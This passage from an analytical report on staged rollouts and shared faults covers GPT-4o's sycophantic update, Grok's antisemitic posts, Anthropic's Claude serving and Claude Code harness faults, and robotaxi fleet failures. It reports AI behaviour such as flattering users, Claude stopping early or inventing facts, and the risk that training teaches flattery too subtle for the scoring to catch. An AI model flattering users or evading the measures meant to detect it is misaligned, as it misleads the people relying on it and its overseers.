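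Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten changes can make 1,024 different models. Removing one change at a time is more practical because it takes only ten extra models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries offer a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Both accounts could be true, because one strong signal could have caused most of the problem and the other changes the rest.

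However, OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, so the interaction may explain how the fault arose but not why testing didn't stop it.

### When more test users make the error more certain

A canary can reveal a fault only if the operator's measure counts that fault as a failure. Suppose that an operator shows users answers from the old and new versions side by side, and releases the new version if it wins most of the comparisons. If users choose the new version with probability 0.5 + Δ, its chance of winning n comparisons is roughly

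Φ(2Δ√n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the chance that a faulty version wins when users slightly dislike the fault (Δ = −0.03) and when they slightly like it (Δ = 0.03).

| Comparisons | Users dislike the fault | Users like the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 97% |
| 10,000 | One in a billion | Nearly 100% |

A larger test protects users in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it makes the wrong decision almost certain and the operator more confident in it. Adding stages to the rollout doesn't help if the operator uses the same measure at each one. Slower stages can still limit the harm if other evidence, such as written complaints, arrives in the meantime.

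### Too few users, too little time or the wrong measure?

OpenAI has not published the size or length of its A/B test, so outsiders cannot rule out that it was too small or too short. But the evidence suggests that the main problem was what the test measured.

The test users' approval seems unlikely to have been a fluke of a small sample, because OpenAI's own teams concluded that users really did like the flattery. The full release brought many more users, and Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that people were complaining by the weekend. It also brought a different kind of evidence, because people could post whole answers and explain what was wrong with them, which a thumbs-up button does not allow. A test group of the same size might have exposed the fault if OpenAI had asked its members for written comments about the model's honesty.

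There is a better case that the test was too short. In its first post, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and said that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Compliments that please users at first may annoy them within days, so approval might have fallen in a longer test. But a longer test could have made the update look even better for other users. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The finding doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it makes daily return visits a poor measure of benefit.

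The strongest evidence comes from the previous version, known as GG, which OpenAI had released in late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that these included GG. GG had been the default for about four weeks, with hundreds of millions of users, but this larger group and longer wait had not led OpenAI to withdraw it.

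GG was also the version that OpenAI restored in the rollback, because an older one would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GG was less extreme than HH, but it still had some of the fault. Azure Front Door's backup was faulty too, as its saved "last known good" configuration contained the fault that had crashed the servers. OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt to compensate, although OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, notes that a prompt changes a model's answers less than further training does.

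### Grok in July 2025

Another chatbot failure that summer was much easier to recognise. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated code used by Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI found the update had reactivated retired instructions, much as a reused flag revived old code at Knight Capital. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

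*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to an earlier change, a line xAI added to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Either change would have reached Grok through its instructions or surrounding code, without retraining.

Grok's posts were public, and readers could see at once that they were unacceptable. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) describes widespread condemnation and quotes xAI crediting X's users with helping it respond quickly. A small canary would probably have caught this fault if someone had read its posts. GPT-4o's test users read its answers and approved of them.

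### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give expert testing more weight and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before launch. These volunteers may also enjoy flattery, but they can describe what they notice.

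GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, shows some of these changes. OpenAI scored sample answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a 64% drop. OpenAI also checked a random sample of real answers in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

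The A/B figures are the more important improvement because OpenAI now measured sycophancy itself as well as users' approval. But OpenAI published only the relative reductions, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy still was. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, warns that training a model against obvious flattery may teach it subtler flattery that people do not notice, which could be more dangerous in the long run. If the scoring method misses subtle flattery, training could make such flattery more common while the test scores improve. OpenAI does not say whether it scored the final tests with a different method from the one it used in training.

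OpenAI updated the default model again on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour, and adds new tests, including one for emotional reliance. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had added a measure of the fault, but it still had a commercial reason to favour the measure it had wrongly relied on in April.

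OpenAI now documents updates to its default model more fully. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) in May and *GPT-5.6* (2026) for an August update. During the August release, the company kept earlier versions of the GPT-5.6 models in its coding and work products, so the update did not reach every product at once.

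More documents do not guarantee better measures. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the system card for another model in that series, Zvi found no improvement on the mental health and self-harm tests and objected that these tests only check whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policy. A flattering answer can comply with the policy and still be bad for the user.

### Staged access in the EU's Code of Practice

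The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. A voluntary code sets out one way to comply, and the European Commission lists OpenAI among its signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations apply from 2 August 2025 and enforcement starts a year later, so neither applied to the April update.

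The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists staged access as one of eight examples of safety measures. A provider might start with vetted users, widen access gradually based on monitoring, or withhold the model's weights from public download at first. The chapter does not require staged access in every case or specify the size of each stage, the soak time or the results that should stop a release.

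The choice of monitoring is therefore crucial. The chapter's list of methods starts with user feedback, which would have favoured HH if OpenAI had relied on ratings alone. It also includes anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with affected people and support for independent research. These could reveal harm that satisfied users do not report.

The chapter's rule on updates is stricter. If a deliberate change materially undermines the provider's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the provider must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change. But the provider first has to recognise that the change is material, and OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

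It is also unclear whether sycophancy would count as a systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues mention risks to public mental health as an example for providers to consider. The four risks that every provider must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, which does not obviously describe a chatbot that learned to flatter because people rewarded it.

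## Claude in 2025 and 2026: small faults that overlapped

GPT-4o's flattery arrived with one update, so OpenAI knew what to roll back once it recognised the fault. Anthropic has twice had to diagnose several overlapping faults, each affecting only some requests to its Claude models. In August 2025 the faults were in the servers and software that run the models, and in spring 2026 they were in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing programs with Claude. The weights of the affected models did not change either time.

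### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Customers can use the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults.

| Fault | Began | Removed from Anthropic's own service | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4–16 September | Sonnet 4 |
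| Output corruption | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs, of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which got worse answers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a service divides requests among its servers, and accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

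An unrelated change exposed more users to the fault, without anyone deciding to widen a rollout. Keeping a fault's reach small reliably limits harm only if the operator knows about the fault and can stop it from reaching more users.

Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first one. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, go to the wrong server. If the mistakes fall at random, about 330 people get one or two bad answers each. If they affect whole conversations, eight people get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 get none. The real pattern was somewhere in between. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and some were affected much more than others.

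The output corruption came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers of Anthropic's own service. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one of the likely ones. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that did not belong, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors.

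Willison quotes Anthropic's first notice about what seems, from the dates and models, to be the same fault. Engineers rolled back the change for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours, then found that Opus 4 had the problem too. Sonnet 4 was affected until 2 September, about five days longer. A rule like the 24-hour follow-up for nuclear plants' diesel generators could have spared Sonnet 4's users most of that time.

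### A workaround that hid a bug

The compiler fault had a longer history. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, even when the model was set to always choose it. The chips did some calculations with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, and the difference in rounding could change which token ranked as most probable. For example, probabilities of 0.3010 and 0.3015 are equal after rounding to the 16-bit format Anthropic used but different in 32 bits. The engineers added a workaround.

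In August 2025 Anthropic fixed the rounding properly and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. But for eight months the workaround had also been hiding a latent fault that Anthropic didn't know about, a bug in the compiler, the program that translates its code into instructions for the TPU. The bug sometimes made a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens give completely wrong results, though only for some models and batch sizes. It could appear or disappear when engineers turned on their debugging tools or changed the operations around it.

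After users complained, engineers rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too as a precaution. They also switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower.

Releasing a fix gradually also leaves some users with the fault for longer. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September but did not finish rolling it out on its own service and Vertex AI until 16 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, reported no ongoing problems on 12 September. Few requests were probably still being misrouted by then.

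### Why the canaries and tests missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations before releasing these changes, and it released the changes to canary groups first. But unlike the crashes that Gandalf monitors for, a poor answer usually leaves no trace in the logs.

Anthropic says the evaluations showed so little partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. If a stray token puts a syntax error in a program, Claude may read the error message and correct the line. An evaluation that checks only the finished program then records a success, even though the extra attempt took time and added to the user's usage. Counting failed attempts within each task would probably have been a more sensitive measure.

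The evaluations were also noisy. If Claude completes 70% of tasks and the routing error halves that rate for the 0.8% of requests it affects, overall success falls to 69.72%. Detecting that drop takes about 430,000 graded tasks in each group, by the sample-size formula from the Azure section. When the error affects 16% of requests, as it did at its peak, success falls to 64.4% and about 1,100 tasks in each group are enough.

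However, this works only if the test tasks pass through the same router as customers' requests. An evaluation sent straight to a correctly configured server would miss the error, however many tasks it contained. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, partly to catch errors like this one.

Users noticed the decline first. Their complaints in early August looked like normal variation, and Anthropic didn't consider them frequent and persistent enough to investigate until late August. Privacy controls then limited which conversations engineers could read, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic shouldn't loosen those controls, because people share confidential material with Claude. It instead asked users for more reports and said it would build tools to investigate them without sacrificing privacy. Anthropic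 can learn from such reports that a fault exists, but can't reliably judge how common it is, since people mostly report what annoys them.

### Different chips, different symptoms

The output corruption and the compiler fault affected only Anthropic's own service, not Bedrock or Vertex AI. The variety of chips explains part of this, because both faults were in software for TPUs and could not affect GPUs. But Anthropic does not say which chips serve which platform, so separate configurations and releases may have protected Bedrock and Vertex AI customers as much as the different hardware did.

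The routing error affected all three platforms, but very unevenly. It peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A customer with access to two platforms therefore had a useful backup in August 2025, if they noticed the bad answers and switched.

The same variety made the diagnosis harder. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so one user might report Thai characters, another a poor answer and a third no problem. Engineers could not find a single cause that fitted all the reports. On 30 August, a bad answer from Sonnet 4 could have come from the routing error, the output corruption or possibly the compiler fault.

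Having different systems can also help engineers diagnose a fault, because they can run the same test on each. Anthropic's engineers eventually reduced the compiler fault to a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, which was good evidence that the model was sound. Regularly sending identical prompts to all three kinds of chip might have shown sooner that the problem was on the TPUs. The comparison would have to tolerate small differences in rounding, and it might still have missed this bug for a while because the bug was so erratic.

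### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code puts a layer of software, called a harness, between the user and the model. The harness supplies the system prompt, chooses the settings and keeps the history of each session. A mistake in the harness can therefore affect every model that runs in it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in the harness. Customers whose own programs call the models directly were unaffected.

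| Change | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching fault | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on answer length | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was deliberate. Claude can reason in writing before it acts, and an effort setting controls how much it does so. At high effort, some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and told users in a dialog box. It later called this the wrong trade-off. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most kept the default. The change therefore affected most users together, much as a change to a shared configuration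 file would.

The second change was meant to save money and time. Claude Code keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the session history so Claude can check why it made each edit. The server stores a processed copy of this history, called a cache, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. If the user returns after that, the server has to process the whole history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which one message sent to a 900,000-token session after an hour's break would use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

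Engineers therefore decided to drop the old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. The code should have done this once per return, but it repeated the step on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Dropping the reasoning each time also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early.

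This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a tester who always started a new session would not have seen it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

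The third change added a sentence or two to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline. During the later investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

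Anthropic had written the instruction for Opus 4.7, but the older models in Claude Code received it too. A user who disliked the new model and went back to Opus 4.6 would still have had the harmful instruction. The instruction also arrived on the day Opus 4.7 came out, so anyone whose results got worse that day would naturally have suspected the new model, perhaps wrongly.

### How three changes looked like one decline

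The table shows when each change was active. The success rates are invented. They were calculated by starting from a normal rate of 70% and subtracting 3 points for lower effort, 3 for the length limit, and 6 for the caching fault in the quarter of sessions it affects.

| Period | Active changes | Average success (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | 67% |
| 26 March – 6 April | Lower effort and caching fault | 65.5% |
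| 7–9 April | Caching fault | 68.5% |
| 10–15 April | None | 70% |
| 16–19 April | Length limit | 67% |

Individual users did not necessarily experience the whole sequence. Someone who had set the effort to high would have missed the first change, and someone who never took a long break would have missed the second. Users comparing experiences would have disagreed about when the trouble started, what it looked like and whether it was over. Together, their complaints could easily have suggested that the model was slowly getting worse.

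Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied nothing was wrong. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded from Anthropic's account that users' complaints had reflected real problems. Such complaints are still hard to trace to a cause, because a user who says Claude has seemed forgetful lately does not give the exact times that Gandalf relies on.

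Regular measurement would also have had trouble detecting these faults. MarginLab, an independent tracker, runs 50 programming tasks through Claude Code every day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to reach about 13.8 points to be significant on one day's results, 4.8 points on a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points on 1,400 tasks. In the invented example, even the largest drop would reach the weekly threshold less than half the time. A month's results would be more sensitive but would mix several periods together. Longer declines are easier to detect. Early in 2026, qwesr123 pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that this tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over a month.

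If task success fell from 70% to 67%, the sample-size formula, with p as the average of the two rates, would give about 3,800 tasks in each group. At 50 tasks a day, that would take 76 days, but the length limit was in place for four days. If Anthropic's 3% was a relative drop instead of a drop in percentage points, a rate of 70% would fall by 2.1 points, and each group would need about 7,800 tasks.

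A company needs fewer tasks if it runs the same ones on both versions before release. If the versions get different results on only one task in ten, about 900 tasks are enough to detect the three-point fall. Anthropic could therefore realistically have detected the harm from the length limit in advance. It ran tests for weeks, but they did not include the evaluation that later showed the drop.

### Why staggered changes hide one another

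Comparing updated systems with unchanged ones can mislead an operator who is also releasing other updates, because the systems without update A may have just received update B. On 7 April, Anthropic restored high effort while the caching fault was still active. A user affected by both would have found Claude still forgetful and could reasonably have concluded that effort had not contributed to the problem.

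Claude Code changes often enough for this to be a constant problem. Anthropic fixed the caching fault in version 2.1.101 on 10 April and removed the length limit in version 2.1.116 on 20 April. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions on both 17 and 18 April. If a company releases 1.5 versions a day and each takes a week to reach everyone, about ten rollouts are in progress at any moment. Slower rollouts give each fault more time to appear, but they also increase the number of changes that could have caused it, unless the company makes fewer changes.

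One solution is to choose at random, separately for each change, which users get it. Half of the users might get change A, and half of each resulting group might get change B. An analyst can then compare everyone who has A with everyone who does not, because B is equally common in both groups. This works less well when one change alters the effect of another, as the new display did with the caching fault. Keeping a small group of users on a version with none of the recent changes also helps. Analysts can compare them with other users to see whether there has been a general decline, which was in dispute for weeks in spring 2026, although this comparison cannot identify the faulty change.

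### An audit of one team's sessions

The most detailed outside evidence is benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which analyses a programming team's logs from 30 January to 1 April, covering 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links her to the GitHub account that filed the complaint.

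| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These figures support the complaint that Claude had begun to edit code without reading enough of it first. They fit Anthropic's explanation less well, because most of the fall in reading happened in February, before the first of the three changes, and the data end before the length limit existed.

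Cherny suggested another cause on the forum Hacker News. Opus 4.6, released in February, adjusts how long it reasons, and this became the default on 9 February. That date fits the audit much better. Later, after reading five transcripts from a different user, Cherny reported that Claude had invented facts on turns where it had done no reasoning, although effort was set to high, and said his team was investigating. Anthropic's April report does not mention this problem, so there may have been a fourth fault, or at least a fourth change that some users had good reason to dislike.

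Cherny also objected to the audit's method. Claude Code had begun to hide Claude's reasoning from the display, and he thought this might have made it look in the saved transcripts as if there was none. His objection is fair for the March data, but it does not affect the counts of files read, or the estimate that reasoning was already 67% shorter by late February, before the hiding started in March.

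The audit has other weaknesses. It covers one team's work on four projects, and Claude itself did the analysis. The team had lost most of its January logs, so the baseline is only two weeks long, and part of it probably comes from an earlier model. The team also ran at most three sessions at a time in February but five to ten or more in March, so the work may have changed along with Claude. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the team wrote the script in response to that behaviour.

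The audit's hourly figures are too erratic to support its suggestion that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. After 8 March, Claude reasoned less on average in the evening and at night than during US working hours. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied that limited computing capacity was behind the changes, although the company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lower effort saves computing power whatever the motive, so outsiders cannot tell from Claude's behaviour whether limited capacity was the reason.

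Whatever the cause, the team's experience is a clear example of common-cause failure. The team had planned to run dozens of sessions in parallel with little supervision. When they all got worse together, the extra sessions only produced more work to correct, and the team went back to supervising one at a time. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ says that in automated work a drop in quality may not show until three tasks later, which delays detection further.

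### What Anthropic changed

The second incident partly tested the remedies from the first. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluations on its production systems. In 2026 it could immediately confirm that the servers and the direct service were working properly, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to locate the problem. The new evaluations may have helped, though Anthropic does not say so. They did not protect Claude Code's own layer, where internal use and evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems users described.

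Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and to keep measuring the effect of each line. It will also restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. These measures would probably have stopped the length limit, since a test of this kind eventually exposed it. But testing ten lines on three models takes 30 comparisons, which would produce about one or two false alarms at the 5% significance level, so engineers will have to repeat any test that raises an alarm.

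More of Anthropic's staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. This makes them a better canary, although it might not have exposed the caching fault, because the new display also suppressed that fault in most public command-line sessions. The company is also improving its automated code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when engineers gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

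Soak periods and gradual rollouts will apply to any change that could trade off against Claude's intelligence. The lower effort setting would clearly qualify, but the caching change might not, because it was meant to make sessions cheaper to resume. A rule covering every change to what the model receives would slow releases, but it would not require anyone to predict which changes could affect intelligence.

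Early evidence on whether the repairs worked is weak. Nolan quotes a user who still found Claude Code barely usable when Anthropic published its report. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is almost no evidence of whether Claude Code got worse in March or improved in April.

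InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that the instructions to be brief stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract them and found that Claude's work improved. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script countered five habits at once, so the improvement could have come from any of them.

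## Robotaxi fleets: one driver in every car

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by a computer instead of a person. The cars in a fleet normally run the same software, including the learned models that predict where other vehicles will go, so they share the same faults. Parallel sessions of Claude Code also share faults, but a fault in a car can cause a collision. In December 2023, two robotaxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart.

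### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a lane for turning traffic, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo car came up from behind and struck it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

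A towed vehicle usually follows directly behind the tow truck. This pickup pointed in a different direction and stayed off to one side, which Waymo (2024) calls a "persistent orientation mismatch", and the software wrongly predicted where it would go. All 444 cars in the recall had this fault, so any of them would probably have made the same mistake in the same position. If one human driver misjudges a truck, the next may well judge it correctly.

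The recall covered software going back to 17 March 2022, so the fault may have gone undetected for almost 21 months. A canary release would have had little chance of revealing it. If 444 cars met one such truck in 21 months, a canary group of 22 cars (5% of the fleet) would meet one about every 35 years.

Waymo began installing corrected software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January, 32 days after them. If the rollout was even, the exposure was equivalent to about 20 days with the whole fleet uncorrected. At a rate of one such truck in 21 months, the chance of meeting another in that time was about 3%. This estimate rests on a single event, but it suggests that Waymo was right not to rush, since a hasty update could have put a worse fault in every car.

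Waymo filed the recall on 16 February 2024, by which time every car had the new software. Only a much faster defence would have helped the second car, such as an instruction to the rest of the fleet, sent after the first collision, to keep away from that tow truck.

### The San Francisco power failure

An outside event can also disable many cars at once, without any update. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Traffic lights went dark at major intersections. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

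The software treated any intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also send a request for confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but the requests arrived faster than the company could answer them. Some cars waited for a reply and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening.

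The power failure was the common cause, and the rule for requesting confirmation was one coupling factor. The remote staff were another, because every car depended on the same limited team. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power failures.

An invented example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose that 20 remote staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. Each car reaches a dark traffic light after every four minutes of driving. The table shows how many cars are stopped at any moment, either waiting for an answer or receiving one.

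| How often a car requests help | Fleet of 600 | Fleet of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| At one dark light in ten | 7 | 15 |
| At one in three | 120 | 720 |
| At every dark light | 440 | 1,040 |

In the middle row, each car drives for 12 minutes between requests. Since the staff release 40 cars a minute, no more than 40 × 12 = 480 cars can be moving at once, whatever the size of the fleet. The extra 600 cars carry no more passengers and only block more streets. Spare cars are useful when others break down, but here the fleet is short of remote help.

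A staged rollout would not have exposed this limit. A canary of 30 cars requesting help at every dark light would send about seven requests a minute, which the staff could answer immediately. To find the problem, the operator would have had to simulate a power failure with the whole fleet in service or calculate the demand in advance.

Waymo responded by sending every car information about regional power failures so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests. It also removes some human checks, so if the software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, more cars may make that mistake without anyone stopping them.

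### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. A traffic officer said that 100 or more cars had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'* puts the local fleet at more than 500 cars, and Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000, so perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the cars stopped.

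Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours.

The stoppage is well established, but there is no confirmed explanation for it. Police blamed a "system failure", and Baidu had not commented on the cause by late April, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The most specific explanation comes from a column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, triggering a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. This is plausible, but the column gives no source for it.

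If the column is right, the safety rule made sense for one car but not for a hundred. Traffic can usually go round one car stopped in its lane, but many cars stopped on the same ring roads block traffic and the vehicles coming to help. Remote help seems to have failed as well. In 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), one passenger says the emergency button repeatedly disconnected him and customer service answered only after more than 20 calls.

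A draft Chinese safety standard, finished in June 2026, would require cars to handle such situations with their own equipment when communications are unreliable or remote help fails. This would remove one coupling factor, the cloud connection, but the cars would still share the software that decides where to stop.

The stoppage also affected Baidu's competitors, because Chinese regulators stopped issuing new licences to any robotaxi company. Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that authorisations had resumed. Apollo Go was back in three districts of Wuhan by 3 August, after about four months. A city that relied on one robotaxi company would have had no robotaxis during that time.

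### Why a canary says little about rare failures

An operator can detect frequent faults quickly by comparing updated systems with unchanged ones, as Azure does, but fatal crashes are too rare for this. If failures occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a failure, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

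US drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, robotaxis would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) takes this figure from earlier research. By the 3/n rule, 275 million miles corresponds to a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need about 20 months. A canary release to 5% of those cars would need about 33 years.

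The table shows how long the same fleet and canary would take to have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

| Average distance between failures | 5% canary | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 32 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 1 million miles | 4.4 months | 6.7 days |
| 100 million miles | 37 years | 22 months |

The test is also hard for a good system to pass. A robotaxi exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even one ten times safer has a 26% chance of at least one death, and would then need more miles to reach the same confidence.

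Operators can also look at near misses and minor crashes, which are more frequent. Bishop and colleagues class near misses as a leading indicator, an indirect sign of how safe a vehicle will be, but say that researchers still have to work out how such indicators relate to accident rates. Minor crashes are also hard to interpret, because the Phoenix collisions did little harm but a similar mistake at higher speed might have been serious.

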